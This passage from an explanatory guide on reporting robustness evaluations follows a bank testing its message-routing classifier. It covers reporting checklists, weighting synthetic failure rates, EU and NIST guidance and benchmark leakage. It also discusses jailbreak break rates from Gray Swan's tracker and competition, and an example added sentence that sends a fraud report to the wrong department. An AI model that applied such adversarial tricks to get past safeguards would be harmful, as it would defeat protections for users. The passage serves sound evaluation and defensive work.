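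Failures unrelated to the skill being tested also have a larger effect when one failed attempt is enough to fail a whole family. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of its attempts, which lowered its family score by 4.4 points. Grading errors have a similar effect. A second judge model flagged about 0.3% of all attempts as possibly wrongly marked as failures. If such errors were spread evenly, they would lower a perfect model's family score by nearly five points. They are more likely to be concentrated in a few ambiguous prompts, which would lower the score less.

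## Reporting the results and deciding on deployment

Along with the scores, a useful report on the bank's test covers what the testers changed, how they chose and checked the cases, and how much harm the failures would do, because no single score shows how well the classifier handles altered messages.

### What to report with a robustness figure

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
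| Model version and settings | A retrained model can have the same accuracy and different weaknesses. For a language model, the instructions and temperature matter too. |
| Threat model | A score against someone who sees only the final answer says little about someone who has a copy of the model. |
| Perturbation set | "Typing errors" could mean one swapped pair of letters or an unreadable message. |
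| Generator and its configuration | Two generators can produce different failure rates on the same topic. |
| How testers selected the cases | If they kept only the cases that some model failed, the score will be lower than on an ordinary sample, especially for that model. |
| Validity rate | Bad cases create false failures. |
| Grader and its error rates | Nobody can correct for grading mistakes without knowing how common they are. |
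| Attempts allowed | More tries find more failures. |
| Accuracy on the same original items | A low score on variants may only mean that the originals were hard. |
| Results by kind of change and severity | An average can hide the failures that do the most harm. |
| Uncertainty | A small group, such as the bank's 40 fraud reports, gives only a rough estimate. |
| Example failures | Readers can judge for themselves whether the failures are real and whether they matter. |

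*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), covers many of these items and adds two more. Evaluators should state what question the test addresses and disclose any relationship with the developer. The bank's report should therefore make clear that the bank is testing its own product.

Some details could help an attacker. ISED suggests giving the public enough to understand the results, sharing sensitive material with trusted bodies under suitable controls, and giving developers the detailed failures they need to fix. The bank could publish its failure rates and describe the four changes in general terms, while showing the sentences that defeated its fraud routing only to its developers and auditors. ISED says disclosure should be proportionate to a system's risks, so a tool that sorts holiday photos wouldn't need all twelve items.

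### A synthetic failure rate is not a forecast

The classifier misrouted 15% of the variants, but the bank shouldn't expect it to misroute 15% of customers' messages. The testers altered every message and made equal numbers of each kind of variant, whereas customers make some of these changes often and others rarely.

A forecast would weight the failure rate for each condition by how common that condition is in real traffic:

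expected failure rate = w₁ · e₁ + w₂ · e₂ + …

Here w is the share of live messages that meet a condition, and e is the failure rate on those messages. The classifier got 5% of the unaltered originals wrong, 7% of the messages with a letter swap (14 of 200) and 22.5% of those with an added sentence (45 of 200). Suppose 10% of live messages contain a typing error, 5% mention another department's business and 85% do neither. The expected failure rate is 0.85 × 5% + 0.10 × 7% + 0.05 × 22.5%, or about 6%. If 30% of messages mentioned another department and 60% did neither, the expected rate would be about 10%.

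To find the real weights, the bank would need staff to take a random sample of recent messages and record which conditions each one meets. It would need separate weights for fraud reports, which fail more often. It would also have to assume that customers' typing errors cause failures as often as the program's letter swaps do. If staff also recorded the correct department for each message, the bank could check this assumption and measure the failure rate on live traffic directly. It would then need the synthetic rates mainly for conditions too rare to appear often in the sample.

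The formula doesn't work for rewordings, because a live message has no original to compare it with. Past traffic also can't provide a weight for an adversary's changes, because once a fraudster finds an added sentence that works, messages containing it may become much more common.

Counts of failures in live use can also mislead. Pan and colleagues point out that converting a count to a rate requires a record of exposure, such as miles driven, hours worked or tool calls made. Twelve misrouted fraud reports in a month would be alarming if the bank had received 40, but much less so if it had received 4,000.

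### One combined score or several

A single score helps buyers compare dozens of models, because they can't easily weigh twelve columns for each. If testers fix the formula in advance, developers can't advertise whichever column makes their model look best. A single score also makes it easy to spot a decline from one version to the next.

However, equal scores can justify opposite decisions. Suppose a competing classifier also gets 680 of the 800 variants right, but gets every fraud message right, including the originals. Its 120 errors are all on other messages, 30 for each kind of change. It would get 130 of the 160 other messages right under each change, where the bank requires 128, so it would meet all the bank's pass marks. The bank's own classifier made 32 of its 120 errors on fraud variants and misses four of the five pass marks for fraud.

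Weighting the errors helps only partly. If each fraud error adds ten penalty points and every other error adds one, the bank's classifier has 408 points and its competitor has 120. But a third classifier with 12 fraud errors and no others would also have 120 points, and it would fail at least one fraud mark, because the four marks for individual changes allow only six errors in total. Its good results on harmless messages would have made up for its failures on dangerous ones. The factor of ten is also a judgement about harm, which readers can't see in the total.

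*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the detail behind a headline figure by linking every score to the benchmark family, collection, benchmark, subset and metric it came from. For example, a reader can trace a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH to the model's accuracy on the advanced questions in MATH-500, as listed by Artificial Analysis. These links help readers check a score, but not choose how much each part should count. A combined score is reasonable for a first comparison of many models if its weights are public, but a decision to deploy should depend on separate pass marks for the failures that matter.

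### How developers and testers report results

In 2018, developers had no standard way to document a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed a one- to two-page summary covering the model's version, its intended and unsuitable uses, the test data, the choice of metrics, and the results. The summary would break down results by groups of people, by conditions such as lighting or equipment, and by combinations of the two.

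The bank's results show why combinations matter. The classifier got 77.5% of all messages with an added sentence right and 80% of all fraud variants, but only 65% (26 of 40) of fraud reports with an added sentence, a weakness that neither of the first two figures shows.

Model cards leave the testing to whoever writes the card. For HELM, introduced in 2022, Stanford researchers tested 30 language models themselves under standard conditions and reported robustness next to accuracy and five other measures. Readers could therefore compare models without relying on each developer's choice of tests.

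Developers of the leading models now publish system cards, which are much longer than the original model cards and describe many safety tests. But Moshood and colleagues found that outsiders can't test many of the claims in these cards with prompts, so the results are still hard to check.

Reporting outside system cards is also incomplete. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where developers and outside evaluators both reported on the same thing, the outside reports included 16.6% of the settings and the developers' reports included none. These figures probably overstate how much developers leave out, because some of the missing settings may appear in documents that the researchers' databases don't capture.

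The same audit found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of the groups. That comparison covers a small part of the collection, but it is a good reason for caution about a score that nobody else has reproduced.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, is a current example of outside testing. It publishes each model's results on 17 benchmarks, two of which measure how well safeguards withstand attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons. The tracker reports the "chance of a break within one attempt", so the number of attempts is part of the metric. In November 2026, this chance on the chemical benchmark was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon.

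These rates don't show what a persistent attacker could achieve. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. If the same few requests always succeeded and the rest always failed, repeating a request 50 times would add nothing. Readers need results for several numbers of attempts to tell these cases apart.

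In Gray Swan's public competition of November 2026, participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. Participants averaged more than 1,200 messages each, yet only 1,179 of the 4,508, about a quarter, achieved any break. Many of the others may have sent only a few messages, but skill probably mattered too. A different mix of participants would therefore have produced a different break rate.

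The tracker also dates its measurements and keeps a public log of changes. Its test items are private, which protects them from leaking but prevents readers from checking whether they are valid. Gray Swan also develops models under the name Cygnet, and one entry in its results has that name. ISED wants evaluators to disclose this kind of relationship, and the tracker links to a policy on independence.

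### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). In the instructions for use, providers must declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics they used to measure it. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover robustness and cybersecurity as well.

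To be robust under Article 15, systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and must resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures against adversarial examples. Systems that keep learning in use also need safeguards to stop their own biased outputs from shaping what they learn next.

The article sets no pass mark and doesn't list the changes to test, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a robustness requirement has to specify which aspect of performance must hold up, and against which changes. Both depend on the use, the data and the model, so a general standard for all sectors leaves room for arbitrary choices. The bank's specification covers both by requiring the classifier to choose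 the correct department under four defined changes.

The EU postponed these requirements in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, partly because standards and guidance were late, according to the law firm CMS. The new dates, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives them, are:

- **2 December 2027** for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring.
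- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

The amendment did not change the wording of Article 15. According to its text on EUR-Lex, a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. The Commission may also limit some requirements for AI in products where another EU law gives equal or better protection.

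Technical standards are still in progress. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a European draft covering both accuracy and robustness, and a separate robustness project that began only on 4 August 2026. For now, a provider of a high-risk system would have to choose its own tests and thresholds and be ready to revise them. Article 15 probably doesn't apply to the bank's classifier, because sorting customer messages isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

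### What NIST and other public bodies recommend

In January 2026, NIST released draft voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the reporting advice in more detail. Evaluators should quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims, and consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals. The draft also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It focuses on what models can do, but notes that many of its practices also apply to robustness.

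The Princeton researchers want the final version to also ask evaluators to report how performance changes when inputs or conditions change, how much results vary between runs, and how bad the worst failures are. They also want claims to distinguish between systems whose work people check and systems that act alone, since 90% accuracy may be enough for the first and inadequate for the second. The same group produced Rabanser and colleagues' study of agents, so its comment recommends its own metrics. But the distinction between checked and unchecked work is useful with any metric.

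A second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, announced in August 2026, is closer to what the bank has done. It presents a four-stage method for building a custom assessment around an organisation's own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, published guidance titled *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises evaluators to match the test to the intended use and to check automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample. Testers can use its advice on grading and documentation, but it explicitly excludes adversarial testing of safeguards, so they will need other sources for threat models and attempt limits.

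### Keeping the test useful

The bank's developers will want to see the 120 failures to fix the classifier. If they add those messages to the training data, a higher score on the same test may only show that the classifier has memorised them. The bank therefore needs new cases for the next test. It can create them from the 800 held-out messages it hasn't yet used as originals, and it should add recent messages to reflect new products and customers.

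Public benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale, because a developer's training data may include the questions. ISED notes that test authors can insert a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that helps reveal whether a model has seen the document. The string doesn't keep the questions out of the training data, and developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training. ISED therefore recommends withholding a large part of the test, though evaluators still disagree about how much.

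Testers who choose the withheld part at random can also use it to check for leakage. Both parts should then be about equally hard, so a model that does much better on the published part was probably trained on it, or on something close to it.

Outsiders can't find the bad labels in a private test, and even careful authors make many mistakes, as the audit of *Humanity's First Exam* showed. A private test therefore needs independent reviewers who can see the items. Testers also reveal their items to the developer if they send them to a model that the developer hosts, unless the two sides agree on how to handle the data. One solution is to run the model in a closed environment, as NIST does in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. AITE began in July 2026 and tests models on data their developers haven't seen.

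Replacing the cases makes scores harder to compare over time, because the new set may be easier or harder than the old one. The bank can allow for this by also running the old classifier on the new set. Suppose the old classifier scored 85% on the old set and 82% on the new one, while the retrained classifier scores 88% on the new set. The published scores, 85% and 88%, differ by 3 points, but the retrained classifier does 6 points better than the old one on the same messages.

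The bank also has to decide when a result expires. How much it must retest depends on what has changed. After a new training run, it needs to repeat the full test. A new department changes the correct answers, so the reviewers would have to check the labels first. If the bank adds a product or customers' messages change markedly, the test needs new originals.

### The bank's one-page report

| Item | Entry |
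|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide which messages the classifier can route without a staff check |
| Tester | The bank, which also built the classifier |
| Model | Routing classifier, version 4. Gives the same answer each time |
| Threat model | A customer who made a payment and denies it, sees only which department replies, and can send about 20 messages |
| Changes | One letter swap, one synonym, a full rewording, or one added sentence |
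| Generator | Programs for three of the changes, and a language model for the rewordings. Versions, prompts and random seeds on file |
| Selection | 200 of 1,000 held-out messages, including 40 fraud reports. No selection for failure |
| Validity | 800 of 1,000 generated variants passed review |
| Grading | Exact comparison with the correct department. Two reviewers checked each label, and a third settled disagreements |
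| Attempts | Four fixed variants per message, one run each, no search |
| Accuracy | Originals: 95% (190 of 200). Variants: 85% (680 of 800), margin 3.2 points |
| Robust accuracy | All messages: 65% (130 of 200), margin 6.6 points. Fraud reports: 50% (20 of 40), 95% interval 35% to 65% |
| Example failure | "Someone has used my card. I also have a mortgage with you." Correct department: fraud. Classifier's choice: mortgages |
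| Not tested | An attacker who adapts each message to the last reply, and combinations of changes |

The pass marks are in brackets:

| Version of the message | Fraud reports right, of 40 | Other messages right, of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38 | 152 |
| Letter swap | 38 (38) | 148 (128) |
| Synonym | 35 (38) | 142 (128) |
| Full rewording | 29 (39) | 133 (128) |
| Added sentence | 26 (39) | 129 (128) |
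| Right in all five versions | 20 (36) | 110 (no mark set) |

The bank decided that staff will continue to review every message that could be a fraud report and that the classifier may route the rest. It will repeat the test after any retraining.

Accuracy on the originals was 95% for both groups, so it did not show that they needed different treatment. At least one variant failed in 20 of the 40 fraud families. Even the upper end of the 95% interval for the pass rate, 65%, is far below the required 90%. The real risk may be greater, because the fraudster in the threat model can adapt about 20 messages and the test tried only four fixed variants.

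In 50 of the 160 other families, at least one variant also failed, but those mistakes usually delay a customer by a day. The result for added sentences passed the 80% mark by a single message, and its 95% interval runs from 74% to 86%, so the true rate could be below 80%. The bank accepts this because the harm is low and staff can forward misrouted messages. It will record how many messages staff forward and how many arrive in total.

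Human review won't work if staff read only the messages that the classifier sends to the fraud team, because the dangerous failures are the fraud reports it sends elsewhere. The bank needs a separate, broad screen that sends a message to a person if it mentions a payment, a card or access to an account. This screen can fail too, since a search for those words would miss "sum1 had 60 quid off me". The bank has to test the screen on altered fraud reports before it lets the classifier route anything alone, and staff should keep checking all messages until the screen passes.

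The next test should include more fraud reports. If a retrained classifier got 36 of 40 fraud families right, it would meet the mark, but the 95% interval would run from 77% to 96%. With 180 of 200 right, the interval would narrow to 85% to 93%. Before the bank considers removing human review, the testers should also search for failures with up to 20 attempts per fraud report, to match the threat model.
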